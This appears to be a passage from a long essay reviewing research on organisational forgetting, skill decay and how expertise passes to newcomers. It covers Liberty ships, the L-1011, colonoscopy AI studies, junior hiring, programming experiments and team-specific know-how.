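Most studies cannot separate skill decay from staff turnover, because researchers know how much a firm produced each month but not who did the work. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, had records of every run that ambulance companies in Mississippi made for an injured patient between 1991 and 2005, and could trace each run to particular paramedics. They found that turnover harmed the companies' performance twice as much as skill decay did, so decay accounted for roughly a third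 of the forgetting.

That proportion probably doesn't hold everywhere. Ambulance work is stressful and badly paid, so people leave often, and those who leave early have had little time to forget. Dispatchers also have to send the nearest free crew, so a company cannot save difficult cases for its best people. An office with a stable staff and some choice about who does what should lose less skill through turnover, so decay would make up more of its total loss.

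The distinction affects what a manager should do, because a flexible rota may persuade paramedics to stay but also lets them go longer between emergencies.

### Experience as a leaking stock

The standard model treats experience as a stock that grows with every unit produced and leaks a little each month:

K(t) = r × K(t−1) + output in month t

K is the organisation's experience and r is the share of it that survives from one month to the next. If r is 1, nothing leaks and experience is simply everything the organisation has ever made. The second equation links experience to the labour that each unit takes:

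labour per unit = A × K^(−b)

A is a constant, and b measures how much experience helps. Aircraft engineers have long used a rule of thumb that labour falls by 20 per cent each time experience doubles, which means b is about 0.32, because 2^(−0.32) is about 0.8.

Suppose that r is 0.96 and a factory stops work completely. After a year it has 0.96¹², or 61 per cent, of its experience left, and after five years 0.96⁶⁰, or about 9 per cent. Labour per unit rises as experience falls, so with a b of 0.32 the first unit after five idle years takes 0.086^(−0.32), or about 2.2 times, the labour of the last one before the stoppage. The result depends heavily on b. With a b of 0.63, the value one study of aircraft found, the first unit would take about 4.7 times the labour.

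Loss of experience affects even a factory that never stops. If output is steady, experience stops growing once each month's production only replaces what has been lost. With an r of 0.96, experience levels off at 25 months' worth of output, however long the factory has been running. Hours per unit then level off too, and if two factories make the same number of units, the one that makes them faster ends up more efficient.

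### Wartime ships

The best-known estimates come from Liberty ships, cargo ships that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War. *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) found that the yards quickly lost what they learned from production. César Hidalgo, quoted in kingcnut's blog post *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, puts the paper's estimate at a loss of 15 to 25 per cent a month. At that rate, a yard that stopped work would keep 3 to 14 per cent of its experience after a year.

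Peter Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to the records in the National Archives and allowed for changes in the mix of ships the yards were building. This matters because a yard that switches to a more difficult ship needs more hours, which can be mistaken for forgetting. His estimated rates of forgetting were much smaller than the earlier ones and "may well be zero". Hidalgo gives Thompson's rates as 3 to 6 per cent a month and infers that an idle yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is right for 6 per cent, but at 3 per cent it would take nearly two years.

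Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, had already tied much of the rising output per worker at Calship, one of the largest yards, to more capital equipment and lower quality. He measured quality by the chance that a ship would develop serious fractures, which endangered the crew. This is a problem for measuring learning and forgetting by output per worker, because a yard that saves hours by building worse ships appears to be learning, and one that goes back to careful work would appear to have forgotten.

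### A plane that got harder to build

The case for forgetting is stronger in aircraft manufacturing, because one company's costs clearly rose. In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), Benkard used Lockheed's records of the hours that went into each L-1011 TriStar, a wide-bodied airliner. Lockheed made 250 of them between 1970 and 1984 in a volatile market, and its output varied between 4 and 42 a year. Hours per plane fell steeply at first, and the 112th plane took 226,000 hours of direct labour, about a sixth of what the first had taken. After that the hours rose again, although the total number of planes Lockheed had built kept growing.

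A model without forgetting fits the first 112 planes well but the full run badly. When Benkard allowed for forgetting, the unexplained variation fell by more than three quarters. His preferred estimate is that Lockheed kept 96 per cent of its experience from month to month, which is the value of r in the worked example above. In 1978 Lockheed added a version with a shorter fuselage, made in the same plants by the same workforce, but only about 70 per cent of its experience with the older versions carried over. The first short plane took about 25 per cent more labour than another of the old kind would have. This suggests that related work may not preserve a skill intact.

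Benkard counts turnover as part of "forgetting", and Lockheed's labour contract increased it. When the company laid people off, senior workers could take the jobs of junior ones, who could displace others in turn. One change could move as many as ten people into work they had to relearn.

He also tested other explanations. If Lockheed had been keeping idle workers on the payroll, hours per plane should have peaked when output was lowest, but they peaked when output was high. A strike in late 1977 came just as hours began to rise, but adding it to the model explained little.

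Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, doubted the case for organisational forgetting. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed the cost of the MD-80 airliner at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s, and they knew what disrupted an assembly line. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, describes what they added to the model: parts shortages, strikes, and demands from airlines with a grounded plane for components from unfinished ones. With these included, the model tracked the MD-80's costs closely without organisational forgetting. At both companies, costs rose a little around strikes and soon returned to normal.

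The three economists had no data on parts shortages for the L-1011 and had to use a substitute, so their account of Lockheed is weaker than their account of their former employer. Forgetting and parts shortages are also hard to tell apart, because a manufacturer tends to run short of parts when it raises output quickly, which is when it has the most new and reassigned workers. Some of the rise in Lockheed's hours was probably forgetting, but 4 per cent a month looks more like an upper estimate than a central one.

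The strikes are weak evidence about long gaps, because supervisors kept the line going during them and the same workers came back afterwards.

*Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* analysed seven years of project data from a firm of architectural engineers, and found that they improved with experience and lost virtually none of the skill they gained. Perhaps drawings and project files preserved some of their knowledge, or perhaps fewer people left. The result reported in the abstract doesn't show which. The firm also never stopped working, so the study doesn't measure how fast skill fades through disuse.

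| Study | Work | Share of experience kept each month | Left after one idle year, on the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Argote and colleagues | Liberty ships | 75 to 85 per cent | 3 to 14 per cent |
| Thompson | Liberty ships | 94 to 97 per cent, possibly all | 48 to 69 per cent, possibly all |
| Benkard | L-1011 airliners | 96 per cent | 61 per cent |
| *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* | Architectural engineering | Nearly all | Nearly all |

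Estimates of how fast organisations forget differ more between two careful studies of the same ships than between ships and planes. Quoting a single rate therefore means choosing one study over the other.

### What individuals lose first

Experiments on individuals avoid the problem of turnover because they test the same person again. In Charles Bailey's laboratory study, *Forgetting and the Learning Curve* (1989), paid volunteers spent between four and eight hours learning to assemble and take apart a mechanical apparatus, then returned up to 114 days later to repeat the task. Bailey measured forgetting as the extra time they took over their first four attempts after returning, compared with the time their earlier progress predicted. For the 31 people with usable results, how much they had learned and how long they had been away together explained 71 per cent of the differences in forgetting,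 while how quickly they had learned made no difference.

Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled 189 results from 53 studies in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998). People tested shortly after training had lost almost nothing. After more than a year without practice the average loss was 1.4 standard deviations, so a typical person coming back did worse than about 92 per cent of people who had just finished training. The studies mostly followed trainees, though, who had practised far less than someone with twenty years in a job.

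Researchers do not quite agree about which parts of a skill fade first. David and Brachet cite work from the 1980s that found that speed fades before accuracy and that people most readily forget tasks with a fixed sequence of steps. A meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues found that people retained tasks judged on speed better than tasks judged on accuracy, and physical tasks better than mental ones. The two findings about speed conflict less than they seem to, because the older work compared how fast and how accurately people did a task, while the meta-analysis compared different tasks. Many of the tasks judged on speed may have been simple physical ones. The better retention of physical tasks fits Collins's remark that a cyclist's balance is fairly permanent.

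Airline pilots are a useful test because automation has done much of their flying for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much of the automation they could use. Even pilots who said they rarely practised could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires. Some lost track of the aircraft's position without a moving map, did not know which navigational step came next, or failed to recognise that an instrument had broken. Pilots who reported that their minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks.

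The study has no record of how the same pilots flew before they got used to automation, so it cannot give a rate of loss. But the pattern is a problem for anyone who judges staff by whether they can still carry out the routine steps of a task. Most office jobs have no equivalent of handling the controls, and nearly all the skill they require is the kind the pilots had trouble with.

### Doctors who had got used to AI

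The most quoted evidence on AI and skill loss concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They compared only colonoscopies done without AI, before and after the system arrived. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies before, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards.

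A fall of six percentage points matters because patients whose doctors find more adenomas are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so the detection rate could have dropped because the patients changed or the centres became busier, rather than because the doctors lost skill. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, treats the result as a signal that needs testing, not as a demonstrated effect.

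A Norwegian trial has since tested for this loss and found none. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a simpler measure that rises and falls with the adenoma rate.

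Six of the doctors had each done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial. They found such a polyp in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after it had gone. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 per cent with AI, then to 36.3 per cent without it. But the doctors in this group who found the most polyps did a larger share of the examinations in the last phase. Once the researchers allowed for which doctor did each examination, almost nothing remained of the improvement. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the gain to last, so the trial disappointed people who hoped that AI would teach as well as help. (How beginners learn alongside AI is a separate question, and Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported better results among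 doctors who had trained with it.)

The Norwegian result is only partly reassuring. For the experienced doctors, the range of uncertainty runs from a small improvement to a fall of about five percentage points, so the trial only just excludes a loss like the Polish one. Individual figures also changed a lot during the trial, with one experienced doctor going from 36.1 to 28.5 per cent and another from 14.3 to 27.7 per cent. The Norwegian and Polish studies both had so few doctors that a couple of unusual ones could shift the average.

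The two studies also tested slightly different things. The Polish doctors were working without AI while still using it for other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. If doctors search less carefully when they expect AI to point things out, the Polish doctors would have done worse without having lost any skill, and might recover within days of losing the AI. That is a guess, but it fits the speed of the change, since it would be odd for people who had each done thousands of these examinations to forget how within a few months.

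### Gaps of a generation

None of this evidence covers a break of twenty or thirty years. Bailey's volunteers were away for less than four months, and Lockheed made the L-1011 without a break until it ended production. Economists estimated r from rises and falls in output at factories that were still operating, where most of the staff in any month had also been there the month before.

Running the model forward anyway soon produces absurd results. At Lockheed's average output of about 20 planes a year, with an r of 0.96, experience would settle at the equivalent of about 41 planes. After less than eight idle years, the company would be back to the experience it had when it built its first plane. After thirty idle years, using Benkard's own value of b, the next plane would take about a thousand times as much labour as the first. But a company with the drawings, some finished planes and the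 knowledge that the plane can fly would do better than it did the first time, and probably much better.

So forgetting must slow down or stop at some level of skill, set by what survives outside people's heads. None of the studies followed an organisation's decline far enough to find that level, and MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument is about this part of the curve. The monthly rate of forgetting doesn't show whether they are right. Even a loss of 1 per cent a month takes away 97 per cent over thirty years, and a high rate may mostly measure the cost of retraining people whom the firm had moved around.

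Labour per unit is also the wrong measure for some losses, because in the model an organisation out of practice still makes the product, only more slowly. At Y-12, more hours on the same process would only have produced more defective Fogbank.

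## How skill passes to newcomers, and what happens when AI does their work

An organisation can lose a skill even if none of its experts forget it, because they all eventually retire. The skill lasts only if newcomers have learned it well enough to take over. The studies of forgetting followed people who already had the skill, but after a gap of a generation the work would fall to people who never learned it.

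### Imperfect copying in small groups

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia after the last ice age. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that Tasmanians lost a series of valuable skills over the next 8,000 years or so. These probably included making bone tools, cold-weather clothing, nets, fishing spears, spear-throwers and boomerangs. He built a mathematical model of how this could happen to people as clever and hard-working as anyone else.

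In the model, every newcomer tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most of them fall short, but a few do better than their teacher through luck or insight, and the next generation copies the best of these. The average level of skill then changes in each generation by

−α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

N is the number of people in the group. α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, so it is larger for harder skills, and β is how widely the copies vary. A larger group makes more attempts, so its best attempt is likely to be better. Skill holds steady when N equals e^(α/β − 0.577) and declines in any smaller group. The constant 0.577 comes from the distribution assumed for the copies. If α is seven times β, a group needs about 620 people to keep the skill, and if it is nine times β, about 4,550. An island of 4,000 people, a common estimate for Tasmania, would keep the easier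 skill and gradually lose the harder one.

In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, the philosopher Krist Vaesen objected that the model makes strong assumptions about how skill varies between people and how carefully learners choose whom to copy. In 2016 he and three archaeologists argued that the model links population size to complex technology only under implausible conditions, and that its predictions conflict with the archaeological and ethnographic evidence. If children mostly learn from their parents, for example, a larger population helps much less, because few of them learn from the best toolmaker. The Tasmanian record is also thin. Wood, fibre and skin rarely survive, so bone tools are the best-documented loss, and people may have stopped making those when a warmer climate reduced the need for sewn clothing.

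This criticism makes Tasmania a doubtful example, but it does not refute the general point that a skill declines when too few learners get close to the best practitioners. The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a clearer case, because the loss was quick and people who lived through the recovery described it to later explorers. Henrich, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson retold the story in *The Cultural Niche* (2011). In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the oldest and most knowledgeable people in this isolated community of a few hundred at most. The survivors could no longer make kayaks, bows and arrows, or the pronged spears they used for fishing, and their numbers fell. About forty years later Inuit from Baffin Island reached them, and they quickly relearned how to make all of these.

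The people who knew how to build a kayak had died before passing the skill on. Their children knew that kayaks had existed and what they were for, but that was not enough to reinvent one. More sea ice may have made kayaks less useful in those decades, but the speed of the recovery suggests that people had wanted them but could not make them. They recovered the skill by learning from a group that had never stopped practising it, so the case shows how well transmission works but is weak evidence of what a community can do without a teacher.

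### Paying for training with work

In many skilled occupations, newcomers work in exchange for training. The economist Luis Rayo told Kellogg Insight (2026) that a master trains an apprentice and in return pays less than the apprentice produces. The lower pay protects employers from losing their investment when a rival hires the trained worker. According to *The AI Becker problem*, a Silicon Continent post by Rayo's co-author Luis Garicano, a law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review, so it can recover the cost of training before the associate leaves.

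*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models how this bargain changes across an economy when machines take over junior work. In the model, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Each expert runs a project of N routine tasks. Machines can do I of these tasks, and do them better than novices, so the expert hires novices for the remaining N − I. A novice who works with an expert ends up with exactly that expert's skill.

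Novices therefore compete to work with the best experts and accept lower wages to do so. But they have no savings, and nobody will lend to them, because a lender could neither verify the skill they acquire nor repossess it. Their labour is all they can offer, and wages cannot fall below zero, so more novices want to work with the best experts than there are places. Ide compares this with the long hours that junior bankers and lawyers work for their pay.

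The economy grows because each of the best experts trains more than one novice, which spreads their skill, while the least skilled experts drop out. Output grows by a factor of (N − I)^θ each period, where θ is larger when there are more exceptionally skilled people.

If machines learn to do more of the tasks, output rises at once, because the machines do those tasks better and the novices they replace go to work for less skilled experts who previously had no staff. Every novice still has a job, but fewer learn from the best experts, and those who don't later become worse teachers themselves. In Ide's numerical example, each expert goes from 1.7 novices to 1.2, and growth falls from about 30 per cent a period to about 10 per cent. Output is 68 per cent higher at first, but three periods later it is slightly lower than it would have been without the new machines. His discount rate implies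 a period lasts about ten years. He chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from data.

The best experts automate too much because they keep the whole gain from the machine but would not receive the future earnings of the novice it replaces. If people value the future enough, the economy ends up worse off.

This result assumes that novices learn only by working alongside an expert, that every task teaches them equally well, and that they learn everything the expert knows. These are strong assumptions, and Ide relaxes each of them in extensions. He finds, for example, that automating tasks that teach nothing does not harm training. He leaves open the possibility that AI could teach novices, which would weaken the argument.

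Automation can also have the opposite effect if it saves experts time. Suppose an expert used to run one project with four novices, and now needs only three per project but can run two projects at once. She will teach six novices instead of four, and her skill will spread faster. Ide finds that this effect is too small to offset the displacement of novices when machines are only slightly better than novices, or when the tasks left to novices still take up most of the expert's attention. He thinks the evidence on AI so far fits displacement better. That evidence comes from the early years of generative AI, and better systems might free more of an expert's time or take over the remaining junior tasks. In Ide's model, once there is work for fewer than one novice per expert, some novices get no training and long-run growth stops.

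### Whether an apprenticeship still pays

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, study a single master and apprentice. The master passes on knowledge gradually, because an apprentice who has learned everything can leave. When AI can do what a half-trained apprentice does, the master has less knowledge left to sell. Apprenticeships are at least as profitable as they were before AI if a graduate working with AI produces more than e (about 2.72) times as much as AI alone. Below that ratio, training gets shorter, and further progress in AI could end it.

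For example, if a trained lawyer using AI produces $600,000 of work a year and AI alone would produce $200,000, the ratio is 3 and the apprenticeship is safe. If AI alone improves to $300,000 and the lawyer's output stays the same, the ratio falls to 2. So a profession can keep training people as AI improves if AI also makes its experts much more productive. In Ide's model, by contrast, everyone is still trained, but by worse teachers.

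In a model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues (2026), as Ide describes it, AI agents can replace people's own effort to learn and so erode the stock of public knowledge. If that is right, people trying to recover a skill later would be short of good written material as well as teachers, because fewer people would have been working things out and publishing them.

### Fewer junior jobs

Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger studied about 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. According to Ide, they found that firms that adopted generative AI reduced junior employment by 9 per cent relative to firms that did not, while senior employment was unaffected. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues used American payroll records and found a 16 per cent relative decline in early-career employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, with no corresponding decline among senior workers.

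These figures are relative, so some of the firms or occupations may still have hired more juniors than before, but with smaller increases than others. Both teams controlled for several other influences on hiring, but firms chose whether to adopt AI, and adopters may have differed from other firms in ways the data do not capture. Other researchers reached different results. Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis found that young workers gained jobs and pay, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues think Johnston and Makridis's data may not be detailed enough. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found little measurable effect on earnings, even though workers had widely adopted chatbots.

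Nobody has yet tracked where the displaced juniors went, which matters most for Ide's argument. He has press reports of graduates taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them, and older evidence that a first job has lasting effects. For example, economists who finished their doctorates in a weak job market started at lower-ranked institutions and later published less. This evidence makes his mechanism plausible, but it doesn't show that AI has started it.

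### Surgical trainees and robots

A newcomer can also have a job and an excellent teacher and still not learn. Matt Beane, who studies workplace technology, spent two years observing surgical training at five sites and interviewed people at 13 leading American teaching hospitals. In traditional open surgery the surgeon needs extra hands, so trainees hold back tissue, then stitch, then gradually do more of the operation. With a surgical robot, one surgeon at a console controls all the instruments, so the trainee becomes optional and spends much of the operation watching.

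Only a minority of the trainees Beane studied became competent with the robot, and they did it by bending the rules. They specialised early at the expense of their general training, rehearsed on simulators and recordings, and operated with less supervision than hospital policy required. His evidence comes from observation and interviews, so it is more useful for understanding how training fails than for estimating how often.

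The robots carried out the surgeon's own movements without AI, and the surgeons remained as skilled as ever. Ide's basic model would predict no loss here, because the trainees were working with top experts. The loss came from the surgeons no longer needing the trainees' help. Beane's *Why the Expert-Novice Bond Matters in the Age of Intelligent Technology* describes a twelve-year-old apprentice sculptor in ancient Athens who hauls marble and cleans up while the older boys take their cues from the master. Chores like these keep the apprentice in the workshop, but they also look like obvious candidates for automation.

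### Learning to program with an assistant

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half had access to a chat assistant that could write the full solution, while the others had only web search and the instructions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI to test what they had learned.

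The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which Shen and Tamkin put at 17 per cent, or two grades. The difference was about three quarters of a standard deviation and would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.01). The largest gap was in finding errors in code, which is what a person supervising AI most needs to do. Shen and Tamkin think the unassisted group learned more because they made more mistakes and had to fix them. The median participant ran into three errors without AI and one with it. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, because some participants spent a long time writing questions.

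Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. The four who had it write everything averaged 19.5 minutes and scored 39 per cent. The seven who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent. But participants chose how to use it, so the more curious or able ones may have asked better questions. The comparison is also only suggestive because the groups were so small.

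The experiment lasted about an hour, and the quiz followed immediately. The results show that people can finish a task with AI and learn less from it, but not whether they would catch up after a few months on the job. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger effect from tools that work more independently, since these tools leave less for the person to do.

Other evidence is more encouraging. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 36.9 per cent described doing work that had previously been beyond them. Some said they had learned new skills with AI. They also wrote down their own unwritten standards so that AI agents could follow them, which they might never have done otherwise. But these are self-reports, and nobody tested what the developers could do without AI.

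An employer who looked only at AI-assisted work could not easily tell whether someone had used AI to practise or to avoid practising. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025 and linked them to two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results were consistent with the contests' qualifying rounds admitting people who used AI alongside practice and excluding those who used it instead of practising.

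### Young mathematicians

Mathematics trains researchers much as other skilled professions train juniors, by giving them small problems that are useful to someone more senior. AI can now solve many of these problems, along with some large ones. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 mathematicians at nearly 60 institutions, conducted between 17 September and 8 October 2026. About 85 per cent were graduate students and the rest were postdoctoral researchers. Over the previous couple of months, 69.9 per cent had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), 76.3 per cent expected more difficulty getting an academic post.

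Brandenberger and colleagues warn that they did not collect their survey data rigorously. They sent the survey out through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, and people who were worried may have been more likely to reply. Almost everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released solutions to more than 700 open problems, so opinion may have shifted since. Respondents were also reporting a change in how likely they were to stay, so someone whose chance fell from 95 to 90 per cent would count among the 69.9 per cent but would probably still stay.

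The written answers show how the training might break down. One mathematician's first paper began with simple but tedious calculations that an older student needed done, and the older student became the mathematician's mentor for the rest of the doctorate. This respondent wanted supervisors to keep giving students such projects even when AI could do them. Another found that asking AI to explain a difficult argument made it harder to work through the next one unaided. Others said AI had made them more productive or helped them understand papers faster.

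Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, propose that departments rely more on talks, discussion, oral examinations and mentoring in training and hiring, and less on papers alone. This would give students a reason to understand mathematics that AI can produce for them. It would also take more of senior mathematicians' time, which is the scarce resource in Ide's model.

### From fewer juniors to missing experts

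Nobody has observed the shortage of experts that many people expect in ten or twenty years. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a paper on software development, points out that a junior developer whose learning suffered in 2025 would not be expected to do senior work until some time between 2030 and 2035. Predicting a shortage from today's figures means assuming that the fall in hiring lasts, that the juniors who do get jobs learn less over years as well as over an hour, and that they don't catch up later. Each assumption is reasonable, but no study has tested all of them on the same people.

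Judging by the hiring figures alone, the loss would be modest. If junior employment stayed 9 per cent lower for good and the same share of juniors became experts, there would eventually be about 9 per cent fewer experts, which a large occupation could withstand. Small specialties are much more vulnerable, as the Polar Inuit were. If a team that recruits one person every five years skips two rounds, fifteen years will pass between one recruit and the next, and by then the people who should have taught the newcomer may have retired. Weapons designers have always been a small group, and many government offices have only a handful of people who understand a given benefit or tax. National employment statistics would not show the loss of a group that small.

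Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that nobody can currently tell whether AI is eroding skill formation across a population. AI companies' records show what people do with the tools but not what they could do without them, and the experiments that test unaided ability are small and short. Fan proposes linking users' records, with their consent, to independent tests of their ability, and varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints or feedback. An employer could run a simple version by having new staff do some cases unaided each year and comparing their results with those of earlier recruits at the same stage. The employer would need to start while it still had experienced people who could mark the answers.

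## Whether a few retained experts can hold an organisation's know-how

An organisation that expects a shortage of experts could keep some of its current ones. If AI systems took over the work of a fifty-person office, the organisation could pay ten of its best people to stay, and count on them to train the others if it ever wanted people to do the work again. This would cost far less than paying all fifty to keep practising.

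A few retained experts could plausibly preserve an organisation's know-how, because tacit knowledge passes from person to person and one person can teach many. A single visitor from Moscow taught the Glasgow physicists what they had not worked out themselves, and the Polar Inuit relearned kayak building from newcomers who still practised it. Colleagues who move together can also carry their ability to a new employer. *Teams and Bankruptcy*, by Baghai, Silva and Ye, studied American inventors after corporate bankruptcies. Inventors who depended on a team later produced fewer and less influential patents, but former collaborators often moved to the same new firm, and those who did became more productive. Employers presumably hired the most promising teams, so an average team might do less well.

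Britain's atomic bomb programme is a harder test, because its founders had to build a new organisation. Those who had worked at Los Alamos succeeded, but they needed years of work and a staff of thousands, presumably because other people at Los Alamos had held much of the practical skill.

### Work that nobody does alone

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued that a firm's abilities lie in its routines, the regular ways in which its members work and respond to one another. If so, an organisation might be able to do more than its best people can. Routines are largely tacit, so they are hard to copy perfectly. Nelson and Winter wrote that firms "remember by doing", meaning that they keep their routines by using them.

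Suppose a clerk in a benefits office puts a note on any claim with an odd address, and a colleague who sees the note phones the landlord before going further. Neither needs to know how the other does their part. If the organisation keeps only the colleague, she will have no notes to act on. She can tell newcomers that there used to be notes, but probably not how the clerk spotted the addresses.

People who follow a routine may not know the reason for it. Levitt and March (1988) observed that routines pass on the lessons of an organisation's experience but not the history behind those lessons. Becker and colleagues (2005) add that a routine lasts only while management's policies are fairly stable and the participants agree, openly or tacitly, to do their parts. A retained expert can describe the old agreement to new staff, but the new staff would still have to reach an agreement of their own.

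Every part of the routine is in somebody's head, and the office could resume work if everybody came back, so none of this requires the kind of collective mind that Turner objected to in Collins's account of collective tacit knowledge. A small reserve is in difficulty because each person's part is of little use without the other parts.

In November 1980, the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins watched the navigation team of an American Navy ship bring it into Seattle. *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins 1995) describes how such a team works out the ship's position. Some members take the bearings of landmarks, and others record the bearings and draw them as lines on a chart. The ship is where the lines cross. Hutchins argued that the team can do things that its members cannot, so describing what each of them knows does not fully explain how the ship gets into port.

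But the same team is good evidence for keeping experts. Newcomers begin with the simplest jobs, such as taking bearings, and move on to more complex ones as less skilled people join. Hutchins and a colleague pointed out in a report on the team that a sailor's career therefore follows the path that information takes from the landmark to the chart. A senior navigator has done the junior jobs, so can teach them and catch mistakes in them. One such person could probably train a new team, though not bring a ship through a busy channel alone.

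Few offices move people through every job this way. Where staff specialise early, a retained expert knows one part of the work well and has seen only the results of the rest. Automation can also remove the early jobs in a sequence like the Navy's.

### Knowing whom to ask

People who work together also learn who knows what. The psychologist Daniel Wegner studied this in couples, who usually develop an unspoken system for dividing up what they need to remember. One partner might keep track of birthdays and the other of insurance papers, and each knows what to ask the other. Wegner called this transactive memory. He later compared it to a computer network and said it depends on members learning who knows what, giving new information to the right person, and working out how to find it again. It differs from Sims's transactional knowledge, which is skill in fitting the work of different specialties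 together.

An expert who stays on after an office closes may remember whom to ask about an unusual case, but that colleague has left. The expert may also have relied on such colleagues for years without noticing how often, and so overestimate what they can do alone.

In *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance*, Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) tested whether a group's shared experience matters when every member has had the training. They taught people to assemble a transistor radio, some in groups and some individually. A week later everyone worked in groups of three, first recalling the procedure and then building a radio. Those trained in a group worked with the same people again, while those trained individually worked in new groups.

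The groups that had learned together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios. Liang and colleagues also analysed videotapes of the groups and concluded that transactive memory explained most of the advantage. Members who had learned together tended to remember different parts of the procedure, worked together smoothly and trusted one another's knowledge.

The experiment used a simple job that people learned in one session, so it is a poor guide to the size of the effect in an office where people have worked together for ten years. The effect could be larger there, because colleagues have had time to specialise, or smaller, if experienced people can quickly tell what a new colleague is good at.

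Later work mostly agrees that transactive memory is linked to better group performance. Lewis and Herndon (2011) report that laboratory and field research has consistently found this link. *The Effect of Transactive Memory and Collective Efficacy on Aircrew Performance* describes one laboratory study and two field studies that also found it, though the samples were too small for it to reach statistical significance. Crews also lost some of their transactive memory when members changed.

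Training may help a new team build this memory faster. Prichard and Ashleigh (2007), in *The effects of team-skills training on transactive memory and performance*, found that teams trained in skills such as setting goals and allocating roles developed better transactive memory and performed better than untrained teams. An organisation that brought back an old function could train its new staff in the same way, but they would learn who knew what in the new team, not what the old team had known.

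### Experts without their usual colleagues

Many heart surgeons in Pennsylvania operated at several hospitals in the same few months, while the anaesthetists, nurses and technicians who assisted them typically worked at only one. This made it possible to test whether the surgeons' skill was entirely personal. If it was, practice at one hospital would benefit a surgeon's patients at all of them.

Huckman and Pisano (2003), in *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, used records of more than 38,000 coronary bypass operations that 203 surgeons performed at 43 hospitals in 1994 and 1995. They adjusted for how ill the patients were and for each surgeon's and hospital's earlier results. When a surgeon had done about 18 more operations than average at a hospital in one quarter, the risk of death for that surgeon's typical patient there was 0.34 percentage points lower in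 the next quarter. The average risk was 1.8 per cent. Extra operations at other hospitals made no detectable difference.

One explanation is that surgeons get to know the staff, equipment and habits of a particular hospital. Another is that a hospital gives its best nurses to the surgeons who bring it the most patients. Huckman and Pisano tried to control for this with each surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations. The benefit of local practice then fell to 0.26 points, and the evidence that it mattered more than practice elsewhere weakened. Familiarity probably explains much of the effect, but the data do not show how much.

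Chen's more recent *Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance* (2021) measured directly how much doctors had worked together, using claims from Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. For two heart procedures, fewer patients died within 30 days when the doctor who did the procedure and the doctors who looked after the patient in hospital had more experience of working together. A one standard deviation increase in that experience was associated with 10 to 14 per cent fewer deaths.

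These effects matter to patients, but surgeons evidently keep most of their skill when they work at another hospital. Huckman and Pisano estimated that a surgeon with a typical patient death rate of 3 per cent, who did 60 per cent of operations at one hospital and 40 per cent at another, would lower the rate to about 2.7 per cent by doing them all at the first. But the second hospital already has a trained heart team, and a reserve of experts restarting a lapsed function would not have one.

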